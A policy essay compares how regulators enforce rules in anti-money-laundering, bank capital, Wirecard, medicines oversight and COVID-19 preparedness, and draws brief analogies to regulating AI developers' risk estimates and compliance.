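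Under the criteria in FATF's 2022 report, a country came up for review if it failed at least 20 of the 40 technical grades, or at least three of six basic ones. It also came up if it was graded "low" on six of the 11 outcomes, or if it failed nine (graded "low" or "moderate") with at least two of them "low". Türkiye only just met the last test in *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), failing nine outcomes, two of them with a "low". FATF grey-listed it in 2021. Belgium also failed nine outcomes in 2025, but all with a "moderate", so it would not have met that test.

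Small differences in grading can thus have large consequences, which gives governments a reason to argue over them. ACAMS's *FATF Gray Lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea*, an article from an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, describes correspondence about a draft evaluation of Austria. The evaluators first rated Austria "low" on two outcomes after finding that businesses outside finance generally did not vet their clients. The published evaluation has eight "moderate" grades and no "low" ones. Outsiders can't tell whether the grades rose because Austria produced better evidence or just because it argued well.

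The list also leaves out some countries that score badly. Malta joined it in 2021 with an effectiveness score of 10 on a scale devised by the regulatory-data firm Vixio. In Vixio's *Data Dive*, China and Latvia had the same score and Hungary, Serbia, Bulgaria and the Bahamas had lower ones, yet none of them was on the list at the time. One reason is that FATF also weighs the risk a country poses to the financial system, and it may pass over places with very little money in circulation. Political influence is another possible explanation, at least for China.

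FATF listing puts pressure on countries through banks. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau told American financial institutions to consider FATF's view of each listed country when they review their risk policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A bank that has to examine payments from a listed country more closely may charge more for them or stop handling them. The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss non-profit that ranks countries by money-laundering risk, warns that listing can deter foreign investment and make financial services harder to obtain, but can also prompt reform. It is hard to establish how much money a country loses because of listing, since the weak courts and corruption that put it on the list also deter investors.

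Most governments that FATF lists make enough reforms to be removed. By 2022 FATF had publicly identified over 80 jurisdictions and removed more than 60 of them. To leave the list, a government must complete all or nearly all of its plan and then receive a visit. Bulgaria's government committed to reform in October 2023, and by June 2026 FATF had judged its plan substantially complete. According to FATF's statement that month, the visit is meant to check that reforms have begun and are "being sustained", and that the political commitment will last. FATF removed Bulgaria in October 2026, along with Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Vietnam stayed on the list, and *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that FATF had put it on notice for slow reform.

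The on-site check makes pure mock compliance difficult, but it is a much lower bar than a full evaluation. FATF does not reassess a country's effectiveness when removing it from the list (Boguslavska, *Basel AML Index 2025*, 2025). By 2023 only one of Türkiye's 40 technical grades fell short, according to FATF's *Türkiye's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2023), which left progress on implementation to the next full evaluation. When FATF later took Türkiye off the list (Report, *FATF removes Türkiye from 'gray list'*), the country's official effectiveness grades still dated from 2019. Türkiye may well have improved in practice, but there is no published grade yet to confirm it.

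The Basel Institute's Basel AML Index has the same blind spot, because it assumes that any country leaving the grey list has reached at least a "moderate" level on every outcome. In 2025 six African countries left the list, and seven of the index's ten biggest improvers were African. Some of that improvement must come from the assumption. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had the third-highest risk score of 177 jurisdictions less than a year before FATF removed it from the list. The index measures a broader risk than FATF does, including corruption and weak courts, but this also shows how much an action plan leaves out.

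Worldwide, legal progress has not brought better results. The Basel Institute attributes recent gains in technical compliance mainly to low performers catching up, in some cases because of the grey list. It puts average effectiveness at 28%, down from 30% in 2021. The weakest area, at 20%, is the investigation, prosecution and punishment of financial crime, according to the Family Wealth Report. The fall doesn't prove that enforcement got worse, since evaluators reached more low-scoring countries and countries already evaluated could not raise their grades. But FATF complained in 2022 that many countries took a "tick box" approach to adopting laws. The grey list clearly produces legislation and a first round of activity. Evidence on whether it produces lasting enforcement won't be available until countries like Türkiye are evaluated again.

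### When governments comply for show

The political economist Andrew Walter applied the term mock compliance to East Asian governments that took up international bank and accounting standards after the region's financial crisis of 1997. The temptation follows from the incentives. A government under outside pressure has two ways to respond to a costly standard, and it will enforce the standard in earnest if

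cost to domestic firms < chance that outsiders notice a sham × loss if they do

Becker's deterrence condition also applies when the government is the offender. Suppose that after a banking crisis, foreign lenders insist on a rule that banks must disclose their bad loans. Applying it honestly would force the country's banks to write off loans worth 5% of national income. Lenders would withdraw funds worth 20% of national income if they caught the government letting banks hide losses, but they can't see the loan files, so they have only a 10% chance of catching it. The expected loss is 2% of national income, less than the 5% write-off, so the government adopts the rule but doesn't apply it. If outside inspectors raised the chance to 30%, the expected loss would be 6%, and honest enforcement would be cheaper.

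A duty to publish the central bank's reserves every month, by contrast, costs firms nothing, and everyone notices a missing figure. Mock compliance should therefore occur mainly with standards that are expensive for local firms and hard for outsiders to check. FATF's ownership rules fit this description, and so would a duty to hold back an AI model after a bad test result. A duty to publish a safety policy is more like the duty to publish reserves. Governments and developers can both meet it at little expense, so high compliance with it would be weak evidence of compliance with the rest of an AI law.

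### Checking a bank's own risk model

The rules on how much capital a bank must hold are closer to the technical problem of AI regulation than money laundering is. In 2004 the Basel Committee, a group of national bank supervisors (unconnected with the Basel Institute), agreed rules known as Basel II. These let a large bank estimate the riskiness of its loans with its own statistical models, once its supervisor had approved them. The committee had sensible reasons for allowing this. Earlier rules had required the same capital for loans to solid and shaky companies, which encouraged banks to lend to shaky ones at higher interest rates. Banks also had far better data on their borrowers than officials did.

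A bank profits from a low estimate of default risk. Under the standard Basel II formula for company loans, a €100 loan with a 1% yearly chance of default requires about €7.40 of capital, assuming that the loan runs for two and a half years and the bank loses 45% of the money if the borrower defaults. If the bank puts the chance at 0.5%, it needs only about €5.60, a quarter less, though the loan is just as risky.

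A supervisor can check a bank's default model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but this test often misses banks that understate their risk. Suppose a bank has 1,000 such loans and a true default rate of 1%, but reports 0.5%. It has predicted five defaults and should expect ten. Because honest banks also have unlucky years, suppose the supervisor objects only if a default count that high would occur less than 5% of the time at the reported rate. The supervisor would then object at ten or more defaults, and the dishonest bank would have a 46% chance of staying below ten in a given year. With only 200 loans, its chance of avoiding an objection would be about 86%.

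Several years of data help, but defaults cluster in recessions, so the bank can blame the economy for a period of high defaults. A supervisor may also discover the error only when the losses occur. The thrifts that lost their supervisors in 1983 had likewise reported healthy capital ratios while their actual finances worsened.

A supervisor can work around this without building a better model. It can ask several banks to rate the same borrowers and question the one with the lowest estimates. It can look at prices, because a bank that charges a high interest rate on a supposedly safe loan probably knows the loan is riskier than it claims. It can also set a minimum that does not depend on any model. Basel III, the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, set such a minimum by requiring capital in proportion to a bank's total exposures, however safe the bank considers them. That rule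 is crude and treats cautious banks unfairly, but a supervisor with a modest staff can enforce it. Schäfer's argument for precise rules also applies here, even in rich countries, when the regulated firms know much more than the regulator.

AI safety rules often work like Basel II, in that the developer estimates the risks of its own model and an official judges whether the estimate is sound. The official has a harder job than a bank supervisor. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the true chance is one in 1,000, decades will almost certainly pass without a catastrophe that could expose the error. Officials must therefore judge the method behind the estimate, which takes more expertise than counting defaults. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a regulator can require transparency but lack the means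 to tell whether a system is transparent. A developer can then comply fully without giving the regulator anything it can verify.

Some of the bank supervisor's substitutes carry over to AI. A regulator could have the same tests run on several developers' models and ask why one company reports much less danger than its rivals. It could compare the risks a developer reports to officials with the precautions the developer takes for itself, as a supervisor compares a bank's risk estimates with the interest rates it charges. It could also set fixed minimums, such as security measures for every model above a certain size, whatever its developer concludes about the risk.

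### Wirecard

The collapse of Wirecard showed that technical difficulty can't excuse every enforcement failure. Wirecard, a German card payment processor, entered the DAX, the index of the country's leading shares, in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of cash on its books probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. The money was supposedly in accounts at two Philippine banks, which said Wirecard was not their customer. Germany has one of the world's more capable administrations, and its financial supervisor, BaFin, had thousands of staff.

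BaFin had reason to investigate Wirecard because the *Financial Times* began publishing detailed allegations of false accounting at the company's Asian business in January 2019. In February, BaFin banned investors for two months from betting on a fall in Wirecard's shares. In April, it filed a criminal complaint for suspected market manipulation against people including *Financial Times* journalists.

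Part of the failure came from limits on BaFin's legal authority. Under German law, a private panel examined company accounts first, and BaFin could take over only if the company refused to cooperate or if BaFin had substantial doubts about the panel's work. BaFin asked the panel to look into Wirecard in February 2019, and the panel had published no result when the company failed 16 months later. BaFin supervised Wirecard's bank directly, but banking supervision did not extend to the parent because the group counted as a technology company. These gaps fit the low score La Porta and colleagues had given Germany's formal enforcement powers.

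Germany's capacity failure was narrower than a general shortage of expertise. Confirming a bank balance only requires someone to ask the bank directly instead of accepting a document from the company, and Germany had plenty of accountants who could do this. But the small private panel was built to review whether honest companies had applied accounting standards correctly, and it had neither the staff nor the habits needed to investigate fraud.

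Neither explanation accounts for the criminal complaint. Gaps in its powers did not force BaFin to treat Wirecard's critics as suspects, and the officials who wrote the complaint could have spent that time investigating the allegations. This looks like a failure of will, in which officials sided with a national success story against foreign reporters and speculators. A kinder reading is that they sincerely believed speculators were attacking an honest company, as sometimes happens. In that case they wanted to enforce the law but misjudged who was breaking it, and the mistake protected Wirecard as much as unwillingness would have.

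Germany responded with a law that abolished the two-stage system and, from 2022, let BaFin examine company accounts itself. This closed the gap in authority and, with new specialist staff, narrowed the gap in capacity. A law can do less to curb the instinct to defend a national champion, and a government that hosts a leading AI developer may have the same instinct when the first allegations appear.

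## Enforcement records in medicines

Checking a medicine is harder than exposing Wirecard, which an accountant could have done by writing to a bank. Neither patients nor most officials can judge a medicine by looking at it, so regulators study the maker's trial data and inspect its factory before the medicine is sold. Afterwards they test samples from pharmacies and collect reports of side effects. An AI regulator would need to do much the same with models. There is also an international measure of medicines regulators, but no equivalent for AI.

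### How WHO grades a regulator

*The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool that the World Health Organization (WHO) uses to grade medicines regulators. The tool covers the regulatory system as a whole and eight functions: approving products, monitoring side effects, checking the market, licensing companies, inspecting them, testing in laboratories, overseeing clinical trials, and releasing vaccines batch by batch. Each function has indicators on matters such as legal powers, staff and money, which break down into 268 sub-indicators in total. The regulator marks itself on each sub-indicator, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", and supplies evidence. An international team then checks the marks and may watch the regulator's inspectors at work.

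The assessment gives each regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, only some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the regulator partly performs its essential functions. At level 3, WHO's target for most countries, the system is stable, well-functioning and integrated. At level 4, it is advanced and keeps improving. The lowest-scoring function sets the overall level, so a regulator with one function at level 2 and all the others at level 3 is rated level 2. This rule makes sense because an excellent laboratory is of little use if nobody collects samples for it to test.

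According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), 19 countries were at level 3 or 4 in December 2025. Kazakhstan joined them in April 2026 and Mozambique in August, which brings the list to at least 21:

| Level | Countries |
|---|---|
| 4 | Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| 3 | China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tanzania, Thailand, Türkiye, Vietnam |

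The United States, Germany and Japan are missing because WHO puts them on a separate list of authorities whose decisions others can rely on. That list included 41 agencies in 38 countries by the end of 2025. A grade may also cover only some products. India and China have level 3 for vaccines but not yet for other medicines, although their manufacturers export both to Africa, according to the Gates Foundation's *WHO Global Benchmarking Tool*.

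Tanzania became the first African country at level 3 in December 2018. Mozambique was the tenth, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). Zimbabwe rose from level 1 in 2021 to level 3 in 2024, according to Sathguru's *Africa's Regulatory Transformation*, and reached level 4 in July 2026. Few people would have predicted this from Zimbabwe's general state capacity. Its health service is so short of specialist doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory scientists that the government has authorised 14,069 extra posts, according to Manyasi's *What China's biotechnology rise means for Zimbabwe* (2026). A single agency can evidently become far more capable than the rest of the state. Skocpol thought overall judgements of state capacity would miss this unevenness.

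Most of the continent has moved much less. In the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025), 37 of the region's 47 countries were at level 1, one was at level 2 and seven were at level 3. Level 2 may be almost empty because one very weak function is enough to keep a country at level 1. In the same report, 46 of the 47 countries could assess a product's quality before approving it, but only 25 regularly checked all kinds of medical products already on sale, a gap like the one between FATF's grades for laws and for results. An official can assess a file at a desk, but market checks require vehicles, inspectors and a laboratory. WHO's surveys in 2019 and 2020 found quality problems in 190 of 437 antibiotic and antimalarial samples that contracted laboratories tested fully. Those samples may not be typical of what pharmacies sell,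 but the figure is too high to blame on a few bad batches.

WHO staff also used the benchmarking data to assess how ready regulators were for an emergency. In *Worldwide Assessment of Low- and Middle-Income Countries' Regulatory Preparedness*, Khadem Broojerdi, Alfonso and colleagues (2021) selected the ten sub-indicators that matter most in a crisis and examined the results for 84 countries assessed between 2016 and 2020. Ten countries had fully implemented all ten, and 20 had fully implemented none. More countries had laws allowing faster approval than had the procedures to carry it out. Fifty had a legal provision for approving products faster than usual, 45 had guidelines for doing so, 35 had a documented way of handling the applications, and only 23 had written criteria for when a crisis justified leaving the normal process. Actual readiness may have been lower, because 58 of the 84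 countries had assessed themselves.

### The contaminated syrups

Diethylene glycol is an industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. It resembles propylene glycol, a safe ingredient of many syrups, and it costs less, so it gets into medicines when a supplier mislabels it or a manufacturer buys the wrong material. It killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Laboratories have long had a simple test for diethylene glycol, but since 2022 it has killed children in several countries, sometimes together with the related ethylene glycol.

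| Where children died | Year | Maker | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | 2022 | Maiden Pharmaceuticals, India | about 70 |
| Indonesia | 2022 | Indonesian companies | about 200 |
| Uzbekistan | 2022 | Marion Biotech, India | 68 |
| India | 2025 | Sresan Pharmaceutical, India | more than 20 |

India and The Gambia should each have checked the syrups. In India, the states license and inspect most drug makers, and the national regulator has limited control over how well they do it. Maiden, which made the syrups, had a licence from the state of Haryana. After WHO raised the alarm in October 2022, India's health ministry said that importing countries normally test such products, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could do so. Each government had in effect left the testing to the other. Because Maiden had shipped these syrups only to The Gambia, no Indian patient could fall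 ill and alert Indian officials.

Gambian doctors found the problem when unusual numbers of small children arrived with kidney failure. Laboratories working for WHO then confirmed the contamination, but establishing a breach was harder. An Indian government laboratory reported that samples taken at Maiden's factory met the standard, and the company denied fault. Haryana halted production there. In 2023 an Indian court convicted two Maiden executives, but that case concerned substandard medicine the company had exported to Vietnam about ten years earlier.

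Uzbekistan required tests on imported medicines, but prosecutors said the syrup's distributors had paid officials about $33,000 to skip them. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, subverting the rule cost far less than any penalty that could have deterred the distributors. Courts sentenced 23 people in 2024, some to long prison terms, so the state was able to punish people once the children had died.

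The failures behind the Indonesian deaths occurred within the country. A chemical trader passed off industrial solvent as pharmaceutical-grade propylene glycol, and drug makers used it without testing it properly. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs* shows that Indonesia's regulator had already reached level 3 for vaccines by March 2022, months before the deaths. That rating was probably accurate for vaccines, but it was no guide to the safety of syrups. The regulatory-affairs society RAPS reported that WHO had also warned of mislabelled solvent in Pakistan, where eight falsified batches carried the Dow company's name and had some links to contaminated liquid medicines.

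From June 2023, India required exporters of cough syrup to have samples tested by an approved laboratory before shipping. From July, The Gambia required a private laboratory in India to inspect and test Indian medicines before shipment to The Gambia. The Gambian rule was a sensible answer to weak state capacity, since it moved the test to a country with laboratories and made traders pay for it.

India's rule covered exports but not medicines sold domestically. In September 2025, children in the Chhindwara district of Madhya Pradesh began to die of kidney failure after taking Coldrif, a syrup that Sresan made in a small factory in Tamil Nadu. At the start of October, Madhya Pradesh alerted Tamil Nadu, whose officials took samples and had a result within about a day. The syrup was 48.6% diethylene glycol, against a limit of 0.1%. Inspectors also found more than 300 breaches of manufacturing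 standards at the factory, which the state had licensed since 2011. Tamil Nadu cancelled the licence and police arrested the owner. The national regulator then told the states to make sure manufacturers tested both ingredients and finished medicines, which the law already required.

Tamil Nadu had the technical capacity to identify a poison in a day, but it lacked routine inspection, partly because India has thousands of drug factories and too few inspectors. The government's willingness to enforce strict rules also mattered. India had adopted stricter manufacturing standards after the earlier deaths, but it gave smaller companies until the end of 2025 to meet them. Sresan was among the small firms the government was protecting from a cost that the industry's smaller companies said they could not afford.

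### American inspectors abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more money and expertise than any of these agencies, and Congress has dealt with several of the legal problems of regulating companies abroad. Foreign factories that supply the American market must register. Since 2012, the law has treated a drug as illegal if its maker delays or refuses an inspection. The FDA can also turn away a shipment at the border if it appears to break the rules, without first proving a violation in court. These powers let the FDA block a factory in Gujarat or Zhejiang from selling to Americans, even though American police have no authority there.

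The agency still has to get trained people to the factory, and most of the plants that make active ingredients for American medicines are overseas. An investigator needs years of experience to inspect one alone, and experienced investigators are hard to keep because the job involves weeks of travel at a time. In March 2020 the FDA stopped nearly all foreign inspections because of the pandemic, and it took years to work through the backlog. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has included medical product oversight on its list of high-risk government programmes since 2009.

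In 2023, American health officials traced an outbreak of drug-resistant eye infections that killed four people to eye drops from a factory in Tamil Nadu. The FDA had never inspected the factory, and the drops didn't need its approval because they were an over-the-counter product.

An inspection's usefulness also depends on whether the factory knows it is coming. The FDA normally arrives at American factories without warning, but for years it usually gave foreign ones weeks of notice, partly because investigators needed visas and help with travel. Suppose an agency visits each foreign factory once every five years, and a factory with serious faults can hide them half the time if it knows the date. The agency then has a 10% chance (1/5 × 1/2) of catching that factory in a given year. Ending the warnings would raise the chance to 20%, as much as doubling the number of inspectors would.

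In May 2025 the FDA said it would make many more unannounced inspections abroad. A few weeks earlier, the health department had announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 jobs. The department said the cuts would spare inspectors, but inspectors abroad depend on colleagues who book travel, arrange translators and process reports. The FDA would therefore have to make the additional inspections with less support.

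Staffing is not the FDA's only constraint, because finding a bad factory can lead to a drug shortage. In late 2022, FDA investigators found bags of torn-up quality records at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in Gujarat. The plant had been a leading supplier of cisplatin, a basic cancer drug, and the United States ran short of it after Intas stopped production there. Some patients had to ration or change their treatment, and the FDA allowed temporary imports from a Chinese manufacturer. To avoid such shortages, the agency has also let in selected drugs from factories whose other products it was blocking. Its officials have to weigh the danger of bad drugs against the danger of shortages, so their hesitation is not necessarily weakness. But a manufacturer that knows it is hard to replace has less reason to fear being excluded. A regulator may face the same problem with an AI model that hospitals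 and banks have come to depend on.

### A reporting law without fines

Enforcing clinical-trial reporting rules requires no travel and very little science. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to publish their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, generally within a year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. The law is meant to stop companies and universities from hiding the results of trials that went badly, which would make treatments look better to doctors than they are. It allows fines of $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation. Detailed regulations that took effect in January 2017 removed much of the doubt about which trials the law covered.

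Detecting late results takes very little work. The register records when a trial ended and whether its results have arrived, so a computer can list the overdue ones. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre at Oxford built a public website that does this and adds up the fines the government could have charged. Becker would have thought the regulator's position ideal, because detection is near-certain and the penalty is large. A sponsor whose results are one year late could be fined $3.65 million.

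The FDA nevertheless sent no formal notice of non-compliance until 2021, and by the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and had not fined anyone. For a sponsor that knew this, the expected fine was practically zero, whatever penalties the law allowed. Some of the pressure to apply the law came from outside the government. In 2020 a federal court ruled that officials had wrongly excused sponsors from publishing results for certain trials completed before the 2017 regulations.

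A shortage of staff could explain part of this record. Staff have to confirm that the law covers a trial, find the responsible person and prepare a case that would survive a challenge. The FDA has also preferred to send informal letters first, and sponsors often publish their results once they receive one. That is a reasonable way to enforce a reporting duty. But letters take little staff time, so their success is a reason to send one to every late sponsor, which the FDA has the capacity to do.

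A lack of political will better explains why the reporting law went unenforced. The sponsors that report late include universities and hospitals, which are awkward targets for a health agency. Nobody can identify a patient harmed by an unpublished trial, whereas a fine on a research hospital would make the news the same day. Enforcement also competes with drug approvals, for which companies pay fees and Congress sets timetables. The FDA's foreign inspections, by contrast, suffer from a shortage of staff, and the fear of drug shortages makes the problem worse. Enforcing the reporting law would have cost little, so a study that used the agency's general capacity to predict both records would be wrong about that law.

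### Borrowing another regulator's work

Small regulators cannot repeat the FDA's reviews, and for many medicines they don't need to. Under an approach called reliance, they can use another agency's assessment and still make the final decision themselves. Rich agencies also rely on each other. For example, the FDA and the European Union accept many of each other's factory inspections, which frees inspectors to work in other countries. In 2026, Malaysia began a one-year pilot of faster registration for products with European or American approval, according to Taylor (2026) in *Asia-Pacific Roundup*.

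WHO runs a prequalification programme whose assessments others can use. A manufacturer applies, WHO's experts review its data and inspect its factory, and a product that passes goes on a public list. The list has no legal force, but UNICEF, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria use it when spending billions of dollars a year. A company that fails loses customers, so the buyers' money substitutes for coercive capacity. Nearly 1,750 products were prequalified or listed for emergency use by 2025. WHO carried out 186 inspections that year, 135 of them on site.

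Prequalification also puts pressure on governments. A vaccine can qualify only if the regulator overseeing its maker is at level 3 or above, so a country that wants to sell vaccines to UNICEF has to build a capable agency. This probably helps explain why India and China reached level 3 for vaccines first. Cheap cough syrup had no comparable buyer, and parents and private importers bought it themselves.

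A national regulator can then use WHO's work through the collaborative registration procedure. The procedure dates from 2013, and WHO (2020) describes it as voluntary. The manufacturer agrees to let WHO share its full reports with the regulator in confidence. The regulator confirms that the product is the one WHO assessed, considers any local concerns and makes its own decision. A parallel route uses reports from trusted national agencies. By December 2025, 69 national regulators had joined the main procedure for medicines and vaccines.

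The clearest evidence concerns speed. In November 2025, Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18. Regulators who relied on one another approved most changes to existing products within six months, compared with up to several years under the usual process. In a related scheme, a network of African regulators and ethics committees cut clinical trial reviews from between six months and a year to 30 days for urgent applications. All these figures come from WHO, which helps to run the schemes. Lenacapavir was also an unusual case, because governments and donors badly wanted it and a slow review would have embarrassed everyone involved. Routine products probably move more slowly.

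The effect on the quality of decisions is harder to establish. A regulator with three pharmacists will almost certainly judge a new vaccine better with WHO's full report than without it, but none of these figures compares the safety of medicines in countries that rely on others' assessments with that in similar countries that do not. Regulators also registered only 198 products through the procedures in 2025, fewer than three for each of the 69 participants in the main scheme.

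Reliance also requires some capacity. Among the 84 countries in the emergency study, 42 had full legal provision for using other regulators' work when approving a product, 33 for using their inspections and 19 for using their decisions on clinical trials. A borrowed report describes the product as its assessors saw it and cannot show whether next year's batch contains the right solvent, so the importing country still has to check what arrives. The Gambia had relied on India more loosely, trusting that an exporter's licence meant someone was monitoring the factory. Formal reliance is safer because the importer sees the evidence and knows which agency produced it.

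African governments want to share more of this work among themselves. Regional groups of regulators already assess applications jointly, and each member then decides whether to register the product. The southern African group has recommended 211 products since 2013, and the East African group 158 since 2015. The African Union set up the African Medicines Agency in 2019 to coordinate these groups and assess some products for the whole continent, and a pilot for the agency has recommended 12 products. A country with two competent assessors can contribute them to a joint team and use the whole team's assessments. Ten assessors from the continental pool also work on WHO's prequalification reviews, which trains them.

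The agency is young, and its recommendations do not replace national approval. By July 2025, 30 countries had ratified its treaty, but Nigeria and South Africa, which have two of the continent's level 3 regulators, were not among them. Countries with strong regulators can contribute the most but have the least need to join. Funding is the other weakness. The regional office told African health ministers in 2025 that joint assessments were irregular because they depended on donors. In the same year, cuts in foreign aid forced WHO to reorganise, and the department that runs prequalification lost 35 experienced staff. Dozens of national regulators use that department's reports, so the departures also reduced the capacity of countries that had not cut their own staff.

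## Digital tools in the COVID-19 pandemic

In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic gave nearly every government the same new problem and a few weeks to respond. Dozens of them also tried the same technical project, a phone app to warn people who had been near someone infected. Comparing the results should therefore help researchers learn more than usual about the governments themselves. Researchers could also test an existing ranking of countries' preparedness against what happened next.

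### A ranking made before the pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, about two months before the first reports from Wuhan. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment". The last category includes political stability and government effectiveness, so it overlaps with general indexes of state capacity. The other five come closer to measuring the specialised capacity that those indexes leave out. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both later had more COVID-19 deaths per head than most rich countries.

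*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* reported a correlation of 0.31 between a country's index score and its deaths per million people in the first months of the pandemic, so better-prepared countries appeared to do worse. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison over time for the larger EU countries and Britain. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

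Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, ran a much more careful test on 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They took estimates of infections per person and deaths per infection, both adjusted for under-reporting, and calculated what each country's figures would have been with the world's average income and climate and, for deaths, the average age structure and body weight. They compared the results with 28 indicators of preparedness, health care, government and society. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two apparent links at the usual 5% threshold, so they required a p-value below 0.0018.

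Neither the preparedness scores nor the two measures of state capacity, government effectiveness and state fragility, predicted infections or deaths per infection. The share of people who say most others can be trusted explained 16.5% of the variation in infections between countries, and trust in government explained 7.4%. If the link is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. Lower corruption was also linked to fewer infections, but more weakly. Trust did not predict deaths per infection, for which age explained nearly half the variation.

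These results are weaker evidence against the importance of state capacity than they appear. Richer countries tend to have more capable states, and Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for income before testing any other factor. They found that government effectiveness added no detectable explanatory power beyond wealth. Trust is also hard to separate from good government, because low trust in other people went together with inequality and corruption, and a corrupt administration is usually a weak one. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained even with trust included, and a comparison of countries at one time cannot establish that trust affected infections.

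### Counting the dead

The index's defenders replied that the early studies had compared unreliable numbers. A government that tests widely and certifies deaths properly will report more COVID-19 deaths than one that does neither, and rich, well-prepared countries also have older people, whom the virus is much more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with the first problem by using excess deaths, meaning all deaths above the number expected in normal times. For the second they calculated

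mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate

Suppose the reference country lost one in 100 people over 65 and one in 2,000 younger people. Two other countries each have 10 million people and 15,000 excess deaths, but 5% of the first country's people are over 65, compared with 20% of the second's. At the reference country's rates, the first would have 9,750 excess deaths and the second 24,000. Their ratios of actual to expected deaths are therefore 1.54 and 0.63, so the second country did far better with the same death toll.

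Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before age adjustment and −0.39 after it. With income held constant, a score five points higher on the index was associated with an excess-death ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average was 1.79. The index's rating of government effectiveness had a stronger correlation than the index as a whole, at −0.60. The United States had the highest score of all but only the 41st-lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries.

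Researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative co-wrote this defence of the index, according to the GHS Index website, but a check within the study gives a better reason for caution. The main result used excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link between the index and mortality disappeared. Many poor countries don't register all deaths, so each of these estimates comes from a model that fills the gaps using other facts about the country. If those facts include signs of weak government, the model will assign more deaths to weakly governed countries, and some of the correlation will come from the model itself.

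One way around incomplete death records is to study only countries with complete ones. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using monthly records from 59 countries. Higher preparedness scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly lost statistical significance when the study analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. This suggests that the index mostly distinguished richer countries from poorer ones. Requiring complete records also excluded most of the poorest countries, where preparedness might have mattered most.

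Under-reporting and age explain why the first studies went wrong, but not the whole dispute, because Bollyky and colleagues had adjusted for both and still found no link. The two teams also measured different outcomes and controlled for different variables. The index's risk environment category, the closest to general state capacity, held up best. It was the only category still linked to mortality under all three sets of death estimates, and one of only two that mattered in Jang and colleagues' data. The rest of the index draws on public documents, so a country can score points for having a published emergency plan. Like La Porta and colleagues' index of regulators' formal powers, it partly measures rules on paper.

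### Where an app keeps its contacts

Contact-tracing apps use Bluetooth, the short-range radio in a phone. Each phone broadcasts a random code, which changes every few minutes, and records the codes of nearby phones with the strength and duration of their signals. App designs differ in what happens when a user tests positive.

In a centralised design, the user's phone uploads the codes it has heard to a government server. The server can connect codes to people, so officials can see who met whom, judge the risk and contact those exposed. In a decentralised design, the phone uploads only the codes it has broadcast. Every other phone downloads that list, looks for matches in its own memory and warns its owner, and the government never learns who met whom. The centralised design is more useful to officials, who can check whether a warning makes sense and trace a cluster to its source, but the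 decentralised design protects users even if the government later decides to use the data differently.

Apple and Google settled the choice between centralised and decentralised contact-tracing apps for most of Europe. iPhones normally stopped an app from using Bluetooth unless it was open on the screen, which made tracing impractical because few people keep one app open all day. In April 2020 they announced a shared system that would let health authorities' apps work in the background, but only if the apps used a decentralised design. *France accuses Apple of refusing help with 'StopCovid' app* (Kar-Gupta and Rose, 2020) reported that France, which wanted a centralised app, accused Apple of undermining its effort. According to the technology news site 9to5Mac, France's digital minister, Cédric O, argued for "technological sovereignty", the freedom not to have a large company make the country's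 choices. Germany had also planned a central database but gave it up in late April.

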